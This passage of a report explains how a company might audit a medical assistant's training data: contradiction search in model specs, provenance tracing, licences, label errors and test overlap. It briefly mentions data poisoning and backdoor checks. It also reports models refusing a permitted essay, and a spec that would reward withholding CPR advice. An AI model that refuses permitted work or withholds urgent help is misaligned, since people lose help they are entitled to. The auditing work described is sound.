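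VeriSpec sorts the rules into 45 topics, such as when to refuse or how to handle a requested format, because comparing every pair of rules would take 81,810 comparisons, nearly all between unrelated rules. A rule can belong to several topics. Within each topic, VeriSpec compares only rules with the same authority level, since the Model Spec already specifies which level takes precedence. Merging the smallest groups left 32, each with between 5 and 26 rules.

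A language model, Claude Opus 5, then reads each group and looks for contradictions. It may report a pair of rules only if it can describe a concrete situation, which the researchers call a witness. In symbols, rules 1 and 2 are inconsistent if they have the same authority and there is a situation s such that

P₁(s, C) and P₂(s, C) both hold, and no answer satisfies both Q₁(s, C) and Q₂(s, C),

where P is a rule's precondition, Q is its postcondition and C is the combined context of the two rules. The context is there to remove false alarms. Two rules may look incompatible until the reader finds an exception three paragraphs later. The model therefore has to explain why both rules apply, why no answer can meet both, and why nothing in the context settles the matter.

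In one confirmed case, two rules in the Model Spec conflict over computer code. When a user asks the assistant to transform a text, one rule forbids it to change anything the user did not ask to change. Another requires that code meant for use should typically run without syntax errors. The rules conflict when a user pastes in a program that contains a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only the code back. The assistant must either return code that does not run or make a change the user did not ask for. It can't mention the error in a separate note, because the user wants only code. The Model Spec does not state which rule takes priority.

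The word "typically" weakens this case a little because it allows exceptions to the rule about what code should do. But nobody can tell from the rule whether this is one of them, so two people writing training examples could easily choose differently.

The medical company's specification could contain the same sort of conflict. One clause might require the assistant to urge emergency care whenever a message describes signs of a stroke, while another requires it to return only a translation when that is all the user wants. Suppose a woman asks only for a translation of a message from her father, who writes that his arm has been numb since noon and that he can't find his words. Both clauses apply, and the assistant can't follow both. Adding a sentence that gives emergencies priority would fix this, but someone has to notice the conflict first.

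### How far to trust VeriSpec's results

The researchers ran the search five times on each group. After merging duplicates, they had 13 candidate contradictions. Two reviewers independently examined each one, discussed their disagreements, and confirmed 5 (38.5%). The language model cost $55.62 in total, or $11.12 per confirmed contradiction. For comparison, Xie and colleagues ran five simpler methods with the same model and number of attempts.

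| Method | Candidates | Confirmed | Model cost per confirmed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 | – |
| Whole document given to a coding agent | 9 | 0 | – |
| Original text, section by section, witness required | 10 | 1 | $58.64 |
| Extracted rules, section by section, witness required | 8 | 1 | $63.94 |
| Extracted rules grouped by topic, no witness required | 221 | 3 | $15.82 |
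| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 | $11.12 |

Pasting a specification into a chatbot and asking for contradictions, as most people would, produced 16 false alarms and found no real contradictions. Requiring a witness made the biggest practical difference, because people have to read every candidate the model reports. If two reviewers each spent 15 minutes on every candidate, 221 candidates would take about 110 hours of work and 13 would take under seven. The costs in the table exclude this work.

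There are few confirmed cases, and some are debatable. In one, a mother describes conduct that put her child at risk and asks the assistant to tell her that she isn't a bad mother. One rule says that the assistant may follow norms of politeness, and another forbids flattery. The assistant can decline to reassure her without breaking either rule, because the first only permits politeness, so this case should not count under the researchers' own definition. In a more convincing case, a developer whose software will read the output automatically asks for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule requires the assistant to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises.

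Xie and colleagues do not say that either reviewer came from outside their team. They reported the five cases to OpenAI's Model Spec maintainers, who responded positively and began internal discussions. This response is encouraging, but it does not mean that OpenAI has accepted all five as faults.

Nobody knows how many contradictions VeriSpec missed. The researchers say that the number of candidates levelled off at the fifth run, but that was the last run, so this is little evidence about what a sixth would find. The tool can't detect a conflict between rules that never share a group, or one that arises only when three rules are combined. The researchers also tested it on only one document. A company could get a rough idea of the miss rate by planting twenty contradictions in a copy of its specification and counting how many the tool finds, although planted contradictions may be easier to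 find than natural ones.

The choice of language model also matters, because GPT-6 Astra gave similar findings at a higher cost and Claude Fable 5.1 blocked most of the requests. VeriSpec is still a research tool, but its code is public and using it cost $56, so the medical company could reasonably try it before hiring anyone to do the same work by hand.

### Translating clauses into formal logic

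In an older method of finding contradictions, engineers translate the requirements into a formal language and check them with a program called a solver. Suppose the medical company translates two clauses. One requires emergency advice for any chest pain, and the other requires advice to rest and forbids emergency advice for any pain that has lasted less than an hour. The solver reports a conflict and gives an example, such as chest pain that began twenty minutes ago. When it reports no conflict, it has covered every combination of the conditions in the formulas, and it gives the same answer each time. VeriSpec can't guarantee full coverage or repeatable answers.

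The hard part is translating the specification into a formal language. Xie and colleagues argue that specifications depend on defaults, exceptions and the distinctions between "may", "should" and "must", which formal languages tend to lose. A clause might read "the assistant should usually suggest seeing a doctor about a persistent cough". If the translator turns "should usually" into "must", the solver reports conflicts that the specification's writers never intended, and if the translator leaves the clause out, the solver can't check it. Someone also has to decide how many days make a cough persistent. An automatic translator is likely to make mistakes on these points, and experts take a long time to translate a whole specification by hand.

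Few clinicians could check the finished formulas, so they may miss an error in the translation. In the assistant's specification, formal logic makes sense for the clauses that already contain numbers, such as dose limits, age limits and durations. The company can leave the rest in English.

### Looking for faults through the behaviour of models

Another approach is to put difficult questions to finished models and work backwards from their answers to the specification. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and asked language models to write a request for each pair that set the two values against each other. In one such request, a user who had to face a board of directors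 in half an hour asked for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing would definitely halve the company's costs.

Other versions of each request made the user lean towards one of the values. Filtering left more than 410,000 requests, and the researchers used a varied subset of 300,000. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. To measure disagreement, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and took the larger one. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

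Zhang and colleagues used five OpenAI models and OpenAI's Model Spec to connect disagreement between models with faults in the specification. Three models from different companies read the whole specification and decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. The researchers were most interested in requests on which all five models failed, because if five quite different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could have followed them. All five failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of those on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7% on the requests with the least disagreement to 9.7% on those with the most.

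Reading some of these cases revealed problems in the specification. Some of its rules conflict. When a request could serve either research or harm, helping breaks a safety rule and refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions. In other cases the specification was too vague. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a firearm from household items, and all of them passed, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The specification gave the judges no reason to prefer either kind of refusal.

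Disagreement between models is still only indirect evidence that the specification is faulty. Models differ in their training data and abilities, and seven of the twelve came from companies that had no reason to train them on OpenAI's Model Spec. Xie and colleagues object that even OpenAI's own models may disagree because they were trained differently, and nobody outside the company knows which version of the specification each one was trained on. Hard questions also make every model more likely to fail, so some of the rise from 0.7% to 9.7% would probably appear even with a flawless specification.

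The method can also miss faults, because models may all resolve a contradiction in the same way. Zhang and colleagues give an example that disagreement alone would not have flagged. The Model Spec tells the assistant to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion and to be factually accurate. These instructions conflict when a user asks for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and all five OpenAI models refused to write one.

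Another weak point is that the judges disagree with each other. On 5,000 answers, one judge objected to 48.1%, and the other two to about 36% each. Their agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge passed the answer because it contained nothing false, and another failed it because it left out established science. Zhang and colleagues treat such disagreements as useful because they show which words in the specification need a definition.

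Researchers who test adherence assume the text is right, but their tests can expose a bad clause by accident. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models against documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A language model wrote test questions for each statement in a document, and the researchers kept 20 per statement. They mainly wanted to know whether a company's model follows the company's own document, as judged by another copy of the same model. Anthropic's models did so 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%.

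Most models scored badly on OpenAI's clause about preventing imminent harm. Under the clause, the assistant should try to prevent harm but also admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. Several models gave CPR instructions in an emergency, and the judges marked them as non-compliant. Training an assistant to raise that score would therefore teach it to withhold CPR instructions. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges read the clause too narrowly and that its wording needs to be more precise.

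More recent work has mostly kept the same assumption. Xie and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of how well successive generations of models follow their developers' documents, and OpenAI's tests also treat the Model Spec as the standard. *MedConstBench* (2026) comes closer to testing the text itself. It tests ten models on medical ethics questions under four constitutions and compares the scores with a baseline. The constitutions had the most effect on how the models treated patient autonomy and justice, and barely affected beneficence (the duty to do the patient good), on which the models already scored highly.

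Whenever someone proposes an edit, the medical company can use the same design to run one set of cases under both the old and the new wording. It should score several principles separately. If it scored only beneficence, it might miss the effect of a clause that weakened a patient's right to refuse treatment.

### Wrong clauses and missing clauses

A specification can pass all of these checks and still contain wrong medical advice. The clause that allows aspirin for feverish children might not contradict any other clause. Models trained on it may all follow it, so they won't disagree, and they will score well on an adherence test. A clinician has to compare the clause with current medical guidance. To make that practical, every clinical clause should cite its source by edition and page, and two clinicians should check each one before seeing each other's answers.

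Missing clauses are harder to find because there is no text to check. The company can use Chan's method of looking for intentions in other documents. If the advertisements promise help for parents at night, the specification needs clauses on children's doses and on when a fever becomes an emergency. If the test suite includes questions about overdoses, someone evidently had a view on how the assistant should answer them, and the specification should include it. The clinicians can also review a few hundred real patient questions and mark each one that the specification does not settle.

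An added clause can conflict with an old one, so the company should search the final text for contradictions again before anyone uses it to judge a record.

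## Tracing where the data came from

Once its files are frozen and its specification checked, the medical company needs to know the provenance of its million records, meaning where each one came from and what people or programs did to it afterwards. A supplier might sell answers as the work of doctors when a chatbot wrote them, or pass on a collection whose licence forbids commercial use. If a hospital later withdraws a page because of a dosing error, the company can also use the provenance to find every record it made from that page.

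### What to record for each kind of data

For a **web page**, the company needs the full address, the exact time of retrieval, a hash of the page as downloaded, and the name and version of the program that extracted the text. It should also save the site's terms of use on the same day, because sites change their terms.

**Bought data** needs a contract and a chain of custody, which lists everyone who held the data between its creation and its delivery, with a hash at each handover. Several parties may have held it. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, describe a supply chain in which some parties create data, others gather it, and others clean it before a developer trains on it. The contract should also give the buyer the right to contact the original authors. Otherwise, the buyer may have nobody to ask except the seller.

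The company needs to know who attached each label, when, and under which version of the instructions. Suppose three nurses mark whether a patient's message describes an emergency, and the company uses the majority view as the label. It should store all three votes, since a 2–1 split may mean that an instruction was unclear. It can identify each nurse by a code number if it keeps the list of names elsewhere.

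A record of **synthetic data**, which a model generates, needs to include the exact model and version, the full prompt, the settings, the date, the raw output and any later edits by people. For images and other media, C2PA, an industry group that writes provenance standards, already describes how to record prompts, reference images, seed values (the numbers that start a program's random choices) and other parameters.

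People often leave out which model generated the records, but this affects how much the company can trust them. A hundred doctors writing separately will make different mistakes, whereas a model that has learned an outdated dose may repeat it in thousands of answers. The company can only find all of those answers if it knows which model wrote them. Some providers' terms also restrict using a model's output to train other models.

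The product's name doesn't identify precisely enough which model generated the data. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that developers usually add safety measures after pre-training, so an earlier version of a model could generate dangerous material that the released version would refuse to. A model can also pass on traits through data that looks unrelated to them, which is one reason to search for poisoning separately.

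Synthetic data is also the easiest kind to misdescribe. Hausenloy and colleagues note that a developer can generate it covertly. No seller or publisher can contradict the developer's account, so a checker has to rely on the developer's own logs, perhaps supported by bills if the developer used another company's model.

### Following records back to their sources

A provenance record is only a claim until someone tests it. The company can do so with ordinary office work:

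1. Fix the corpus and its Merkle root first, so that nobody can tidy up the chosen records.
2. Draw records at random from each source separately. Someone who did not compile the corpus should do this, and should save the random seed so that others can repeat the draw.
3. Follow each record to its source, using evidence the compiler does not control where possible. For a web page this might be a public archive's copy from around the same date. For a bought record it might be a call to the doctor named as the author.
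4. Compare the content with the source, allowing for the cleaning steps in the transformation log.
5. Compare the licence or contract at the source with the one in the record.
6. Count the failures for each source. A record that nobody can trace is a failure, and the checker must not replace it with an easier one.

A web page does not fail the check just because it has changed since the company copied it. When Idahl and colleagues compared live pages with the stored text, so few still matched that a strict comparison would reject nearly everything. The checker should use the saved copy and look for an archived one to confirm it. Generating a synthetic answer again may also give a different result, so the checker compares the record with the stored raw output.

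Now suppose the company applies this to the assistant's corpus. The clinicians' share turns out to have two parts: 50,000 answers they wrote themselves and 200,000 variations that they had a language model produce from those answers. Before the draw, the company decides to reject any source with a failure rate above 5%. It draws 200 records from each source and counts each failed record once, under the first fault found. (How many to draw depends on how rare a fault the company needs to catch.)

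| Source | Records in corpus | Drawn | No source found | Content differs | Licence differs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health websites | 400,000 | 200 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3% |
| Outside supplier | 350,000 | 200 | 31 | 9 | 22 | 31% |
| Clinicians' own answers | 50,000 | 200 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| Variations made by a model | 200,000 | 200 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

The supplier fails badly. Of its 31 untraceable records, 28 name the same clinic, and the clinic says it has never sold data. The 22 licence failures come from a research collection that the supplier lists as "open", although its creators forbid commercial use.

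A single figure for the whole corpus would have made this harder to see. Adding up the columns gives 74 failures in 800, or 9.25%. That is too low for the corpus, because the supplier provided 35% of the records but only 25% of the sample. Weighting each source by its size gives 12.5%.

Deleting only the 62 bad records would leave about 108,000 more if the supplier's 350,000 records fail at the same rate as the sample, so the company should set the whole delivery aside. If the supplier can show which batches came from the clinic and the research collection, the company can drop those and draw a fresh sample from the rest. It should not retest the same 200 records, because the supplier now knows which ones they are. Whatever remains becomes a new version of the corpus with its own root.

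This check works best against carelessness, because a dishonest supplier could invent a clinic, a contract and a doctor who answers the phone. Like any spot check, it would also probably miss a few hundred planted records.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that publishers trace their data by embedding canary tokens, strings that appear nowhere else, in their more dangerous material and then looking for signs of the tokens in AI models. The medical company could search the supplier's records for any tokens that publishers have told it about. This would only catch copying from publishers who use tokens, and only if nobody had removed them.

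### How unreliable inherited licences are

The licence failures in the example are invented, but the problem is common. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning and legal researchers, published the best-known audit of it in 2023. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues traced more than 1,800 fine-tuning text datasets back through their sources and creators to the licences their authors had chosen. They then compared those licences with the ones shown on popular hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub.

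The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and their error rate was above 50%. Tracing the datasets by hand reduced the share with no known licence to about 30%. Much of the missing information therefore existed but was lost as people copied and repackaged the data.

The group's later audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (December 2024), covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. A buyer who reads only the dataset's licence can therefore easily miss a restriction on its sources. That restriction may not always bind the buyer, since copyright law allows some uses without permission, but the company's lawyers need to know about it.

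Both audits are a couple of years old, and the hosting sites may have improved since. They also covered mainly public datasets, so they don't measure the error rate for private suppliers. A wrong licence doesn't mean the rest of the provenance is wrong. Still, with error rates this high, the company should not accept any inherited licence without tracing it to its source.

### Formats for keeping the record

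The company could keep all this in a spreadsheet, but a standard format lets other people's software read it. The three main families of formats differ in how much detail they allow and who backs them.

**C2PA credentials** began as a way to show the origin of photographs and other media. A credential is a signed list of statements about a file, linked to it by a hash. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends them to training data. A dataset in a single file gets one credential. For a dataset with many files, a top-level credential lists each file's address and hash, and can list the training, test and evaluation portions separately. A text dataset can't hold an embedded credential, so the credential goes in a separate file. A fine-tuned model's credential can list the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as the model's "ingredients".

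The signer uses the same kind of certificate that secures websites. A certificate authority vouches for the signer's identity, and C2PA has kept an official list of trusted authorities since January 2024 (C2PA, 2025). The authority does not vouch for the signer's statements.

Processing data can also break the record of where it came from. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, point out that cropping or resizing a photograph breaks the link to the camera's original signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but then everyone has to trust that software. They conclude that current systems cannot fully verify the stage at which a company cleans, filters and rewrites raw material to make a training set.

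Balan and colleagues report that several camera makers and image generators now attach credentials automatically. The public health pages in the assistant's corpus are mostly text, so they will rarely have credentials. If a page includes a signed image or document, the company should also look for a statement of whether others may train on it. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024) gives creators a standard way to make this statement.

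**Bills of materials** list the parts of a piece of software, and both main standards for them now cover AI. One of them, the Linux Foundation's SPDX, is at stable version 3.0.1. SPDX released a candidate for version 3.1, with an updated dataset section, for testing in January 2026 (SPDX, 2026), and a second candidate was due to follow.

A particularly useful rule in SPDX's *Dataset* profile requires every dataset to have exactly one declared licence and one concluded licence. The declared licence is the one that came with the data, and the concluded licence is the one the record's writer believes applies after looking into it. For the research collection in the example, these would be "open" and "non-commercial". A 2024 draft, OMG's *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), v3.0*, advises writers to explain any difference. But a writer can satisfy the rule without checking anything by entering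 a value that means "no assertion".

*What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes a tool that gathers a dataset's details from places such as Hugging Face, GitHub and user guides, then flags conflicts between them, including conflicting licences. It could have flagged the supplier's "open" label if the research collection's own page was among its sources. It is a demonstration version, available on request.

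The other standard is CycloneDX, from OWASP, a software security non-profit. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) says that a dataset entry should cover the data's sources and how the developer selected, acquired and processed the data. The library documentation on HexDocs also shows fields for the people who own, oversee and safeguard the data. Version 1.7 added citations, which OWASP's *CycloneDX v1.7 released* describes as a formal way to state where a piece of information came from and who is responsible for it. With citations, the medical company could mark the licence field as the supplier's claim and the hash as its own measurement.

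Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* makes both the citations and the signature optional. A bill of materials with neither is anonymous, though some systems now generate signed ones automatically.

**Croissant**, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is the most detailed of the three for datasets. Version 1.1 (*Croissant Format Specification*, 2026) can attach provenance to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. It records entities (the data), activities (such as a web crawl) and agents (the people or programs responsible). One example gives the name of a crawl, the time it ended and the organisation that ran it. In another, each label in a table links to the annotator listed in the same row, so the medical company could describe a million records with one short file and a few extra columns.

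The examples don't cover everything the company needs. The one for machine-made labels lists the generating program and its version but not the prompt, and the one for human labels leaves out the annotators' instructions. The company would have to add columns for the prompt and the instructions. It also should not copy the hashes in such examples. Croissant's opening example labels two 32-character values as SHA-256, though they are half the proper length, and C2PA's example uses the same hash for a model and its training dataset.

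MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets now have Croissant descriptions. This is good evidence that people can use the format, but weak evidence about provenance, because version 1.1 requires a licence and a creator but only recommends the provenance fields. Hosting sites can also fill in descriptions automatically from existing documentation, so they may repeat old licence errors.

| Format | What it can express | Who vouches for it |
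|---|---|---|
| C2PA credentials | Hashes of files, their ingredients, prompts and settings | The signer, whose identity a certificate authority confirms |
| SPDX 3.0.1 | Declared and concluded licences, preparation, access | Whoever wrote the file, unless someone signs it separately |
| CycloneDX 1.7 | Sources, acquisition, processing, responsible people | The party cited for each field, if the writer adds citations |
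| Croissant 1.1 | Origin and processing down to a single value, permitted uses | Whoever wrote the description, or the site that generated it |

For the assistant, Croissant makes the most sense for the records themselves, with SPDX's two licence fields added. The company can then include the Croissant file in its manifest and sign it with everything else. The format matters much less than whether anyone has traced a sample of records back to their sources.

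### What disclosure laws add

Two laws now require developers to publish something about their training data. California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who develops a generative AI system for public use in the state, or substantially modifies one, must post a high-level summary of the datasets behind it. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so it would probably cover the medical company. The summary has to include:

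- the sources or owners of the datasets
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material
- when the developer collected the data
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The EU's AI Act puts a similar duty on providers of general-purpose models, so it probably doesn't apply to the medical company. The European Commission published the template for the providers' summaries in July 2025. A provider lists its main public datasets and the web domains it scraped most heavily, normally the top 10% by amount of content. It also names the models that generated any synthetic data, which AB 2013 does not require. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026.

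These summaries can be evidence against a developer that lies, for example if it claims that it used no personal data and a leak proves otherwise. They can also help a publisher discover that a developer scraped its site. But nobody can use them to verify a record, because the EU template asks for domains but not for page addresses, retrieval times or hashes. A small website that supplied forty pages of bad advice would probably fall outside the top 10%. For commercially licensed data, a provider has to disclose little more than that it has licences and what type of content they cover.

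California's law lets developers give the number of data points as a range. The medical company could accurately write "question-and-answer records licensed from a commercial supplier" whether 1% or 31% of the records failed the trace. Developers have reasons to prefer summaries this coarse, since a full list would help competitors and could expose private contracts.

To get round this, Hausenloy and colleagues propose requiring developers and data vendors above a certain threshold to disclose their pre-training and fine-tuning datasets to a third-party evaluator. The evaluator could then run the same trace-back check on records it chose itself. No law yet requires this disclosure, and the evaluator would also need the contracts and raw logs.

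### Correct provenance and harmful content

A perfect trace shows only that a record's stated origin is true. The clinician's 8-gram paracetamol answer would pass, and so would a stranger's false advice on a health forum, because the origins of both are recorded correctly. C2PA's guiding principles similarly limit its specifications to checking whether provenance statements belong to the file, are correctly formed and are free from tampering, without judging whether the provenance is good or bad. The company still needs people who know medicine to read the answers.

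## Checking the contents against written requirements

Before anyone reads the assistant's answers, the reviewers must agree on what counts as a fault. The requirement "The records must be medically accurate" is too vague, because one pharmacist may reject an answer that leaves out a common side effect and another may accept it. The company needs to turn each requirement into a test with a pass mark. It should freeze the tests together with the records, so that nobody can loosen the tests after seeing the results.

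For the medical assistant, the tests might look like this, with invented pass marks:

| Requirement | Test | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Format and range | A program looks for missing fields and compares doses with the formulary | Any missing field; any excessive dose that a pharmacist has not cleared |
| Correct labels | A second nurse labels a random sample without seeing the first label | More than 1% wrong after discussion |
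| True statements | A program compares claims with a medical database; pharmacists read a sample | Any dangerous error; more than 1% minor ones |
| No forbidden material | Programs search for known illegal files and personal details | Any confirmed item |
| Agreement with the specification | Clinicians compare answers with the clause that applies | Any breach of an emergency clause |
| Coverage of the intended use | A program counts the records for each kind of patient and problem | Any combination below its minimum |
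| No overlap with test questions | A program compares every record with every test question | Any close duplicate |

Format and range tests take the least effort, since a program can apply them to a million records in minutes. To catch the paracetamol error, the program finds the drug's name and the amount, converts the amount to grams and compares it with the daily limit of 4. This catches "up to 8 grams a day" but misses "two tablets every two hours", which comes to 12 grams a day if each tablet contains half a gram. It also wrongly flags "never take 8 grams a day". A pharmacist therefore has to check the records the program flags, and the company can't assume that the others are correct.

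The company can group the records by clause and check each group against the specification. For the stroke clause, a program collects every question that mentions a numb arm or slurred speech, and a clinician checks that each answer tells the user to call an ambulance. Two language models could read the answers first, but the three model judges that Zhang and colleagues used often disagreed about compliance, so a clinician should settle the cases on which the two models differ. An answer that follows a faulty clause will still pass this check, so the company checked the specification first.

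### Labels, and a program that looks for wrong ones

Confident learning is a common way to find wrong labels without reading everything. Suppose nurses have labelled each patient's question "emergency", "urgent" or "routine". The company trains a small model on most of the labelled questions and uses it to predict the labels of the rest. It repeats this with different questions held out until every question has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. For each label, the company then averages the probability the model gives that label on the questions nurses assigned to it. This average becomes the label's threshold. If the threshold for "emergency" is 0.8, a question labelled "routine" is suspect when the model gives "emergency" a probability above 0.8.

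The method assumes that most labels are right, because the model learns from the same labels it is checking. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, tested what happens when many labels are wrong in the same way. RVL-CDIP is a public set of 400,000 scanned pages from the archives of tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Seven student volunteers read every page over about two years, and the project lead reviewed every page they rejected or were unsure about. They found 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 1.5% for résumés and 31.3% for letters.

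Larson and Leach then ran confident learning with eleven models on the 40,000 pages of the test portion, where the reviewers had judged 11.8% of the labels wrong or doubtful. Depending on the model, the method estimated that 2% to 6% of the labels were wrong, and the pages it flagged included only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. It found the fewest wrong labels when used with the most accurate model.

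This happened because the errors followed a pattern. Of the documents labeled as letters that the reviewers moved to another category, 84% were memos. A model trained on these labels learns to classify that sort of memo as a letter, and the better it learns this, the less likely its predictions are to differ from the wrong labels. The dataset's creators had never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach had to write their own, and some of the errors they count are disagreements about where a category ends. Their reviewers' agreement on a sample of 1,500 pages was 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

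Confident learning is still useful for deciding what to read first. Between 40% and 57% of the flagged pages had wrong labels, so reading them would turn up errors three to five times as fast as reading at random. For the assistant, it would probably catch the mistakes of a tired nurse who clicked the wrong button a few dozen times, but not an instruction for every nurse to mark recent chest pain as "routine". Only a clinician who reads the instructions, or who labels a sample without them, is likely to notice that.

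Reading a sample can also underestimate the error rate. The same group had earlier read 16,000 of the training pages and put the rate at 9.8%. The full review found 10.45% in the training pages, and chance alone doesn't easily explain the gap. Larson and Leach suggest that people who read a whole category see more of its borderline cases. The company could approximate this by giving each reviewer all the sampled records on one topic.

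### Medical facts

A program can check some facts by breaking answers into simple claims. For example, it extracts a drug, a relation and a condition from "ibuprofen can help with a headache", then looks for the same three items in a knowledge graph, a database of such relations. If the graph has no match, a pharmacist reads the answer. Alber and colleagues reported screening medical text against a knowledge graph this way in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article.

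Such a check depends on how much detail the graph contains. "Aspirin reduces fever" is true, so an answer that recommends aspirin for a feverish six-year-old may pass unless the graph records the patient's age. If the graph is older than the current guidance, the check can flag a correct new dose as an error. An answer might also pass because it contains no false statements, even though it fails to tell a woman with signs of a stroke to call an ambulance.

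Another option is to ask a language model whether an answer is correct. *Safactory* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) reports a test of DeepEval, an existing tool that does this, on about 100 false answers from TruthfulQA, a public set of questions that people often get wrong. DeepEval caught 94% of the false answers. This may overstate the tool's accuracy, because the model's training data could have included the questions and their correct answers. That data will contain far less about the dose of a rarely used drug for a patient with kidney disease. The company should therefore test any such tool on errors that its own pharmacists have written.

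### Illegal material and personal data

Some material must not appear in a dataset at all. LAION-5B is a public dataset of billions of web addresses for images, with captions. Investigators found that some of the addresses pointed to child sexual abuse images, and the publisher later released a cleaned version. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known images, so a company can check a collection without its staff viewing the images. A hash list can't identify an image that nobody has reported before, and a cleaned release doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded or models they have already trained. The assistant's corpus is text, but the company would need this check before adding images such as photographs of rashes.

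Personal details are a more likely problem for the assistant, and the programs that look for them vary widely in how many they find. Larson and Leach compared four on 1,773 documents that people had already marked up. Microsoft's Presidio found 97% of the documents that contained a US Social Security number, Google's tool found 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. People had marked eleven kinds of sensitive detail, seven of which none of the programs could detect. Larson and Leach instead relied on human readers, who found sensitive details in 15,956 of the 400,000 pages.

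In a test on 445 résumés, replacing each personal detail with an invented one of the same type changed none of a document classifier's predictions. The medical company can do the same with names and addresses but should be careful with ages. If a program changes a patient's age from six to 34, a dose that was correct in the original record will be wrong in the new one.

### Running many checks at once

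Shanghai AI Laboratory's tool combines 23 checkers for 13 kinds of risk, including toxic language, personal data, false statements, answers that ignore the instruction, and flipped labels. The checkers work in four ways:

- fixed rules, such as a pattern that matches phone numbers
- language models that judge each record
- smaller models trained to recognise one kind of problem
- a statistical search of the whole dataset for signs of a backdoor

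The laboratory tested the tool on about 100 bad records of each kind. It caught 80.46% of them on average, compared with 48.62% for DeepEval, the best of the four alternatives. Models built for one purpose did very well at that purpose but badly on other kinds of bad records. Llama Guard, for example, caught 99% of the harmful content but did much worse on flipped labels and false statements. These results are decent evidence for combining methods, but the laboratory made some of the bad records itself by altering good ones, and errors that occur naturally may be harder to spot.

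The laboratory measured how many bad records the tool caught but did not report how many good ones it flagged by mistake. If each of the 23 checkers wrongly flagged 0.5% of good records, and their mistakes were independent, together they would flag about 11% of a clean corpus. With a million records, someone would have to read 109,000 false alarms. The medical company should measure false alarms on a few thousand records that its clinicians have already approved, then switch off or adjust the worst checkers.

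### Overlap with the test questions

The company will also test the finished assistant on questions with known answers. If those questions are in the training corpus, a high score may only show that the model has memorized them. The usual check looks for short runs of words that appear in both the test questions and the corpus, which catches copies but misses rewording. For example, a search for shared five-word runs would not match "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult?" with "How much paracetamol can a grown-up safely take in a day?"

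Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, uses three stages to find both kinds of overlap in collections of physics problems:

1. A program lists every run of five words in each problem. It divides the number of runs that two problems share by the number of different runs in the pair, and flags the pair if the result is at least 0.4.
2. A model turns each problem into a list of numbers, or embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program flags pairs whose similarity is at least 0.85, where 1 is the maximum.
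3. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads each pair from stage 2 and decides whether the two are versions of the same problem or merely about the same topic.

Yang tried this on SciInstruct, a public training set with about 42,000 problems in the relevant subjects. Stage 1, the word check, found no overlap with six public physics tests. Stage 2 flagged 4,846 pairs, and stage 3 confirmed 134 of them as near-duplicates. A company that used only the word check would have reported no overlap, and one that deleted everything stage 2 flagged would have removed mostly good material.

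The result depends heavily on the threshold. In another sample of 1,679 problems, the share that stage 2 flagged rose from 4.7% to 27.1% as Yang lowered the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80. "No overlap" on a certificate therefore means little unless the certificate also gives the thresholds. Yang spot-checked the language model's decisions by hand but has not yet measured them against a set of human judgements. The count of 134 may also be too low, since a duplicate that scores 0.84 never reaches stage 3.

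Templates cause another kind of overlap. Larson and Leach counted two pages as near-duplicates if they were the same form with different details filled in, and found that 35.2% of RVL-CDIP's test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The true share is probably higher, because their method missed about one in six of the matching pairs they had identified by hand. Splitting the pages into new training and test sets would not help, because duplicates occur throughout the collection.

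The assistant has the same problem with the 200,000 variations that a language model wrote from the clinicians' answers. If the company picks test questions at random, the training corpus will contain records based on the same original answers as many of them. The company should put each original answer and all its variations either in the test set or in the training corpus.

### Covering the intended use, with aviation as the model

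All of these tests look for faults in records the company has. They can't reveal that the corpus contains almost nothing about a subject, such as taking medicines while breastfeeding. Aviation regulators are working out how to test for such gaps.

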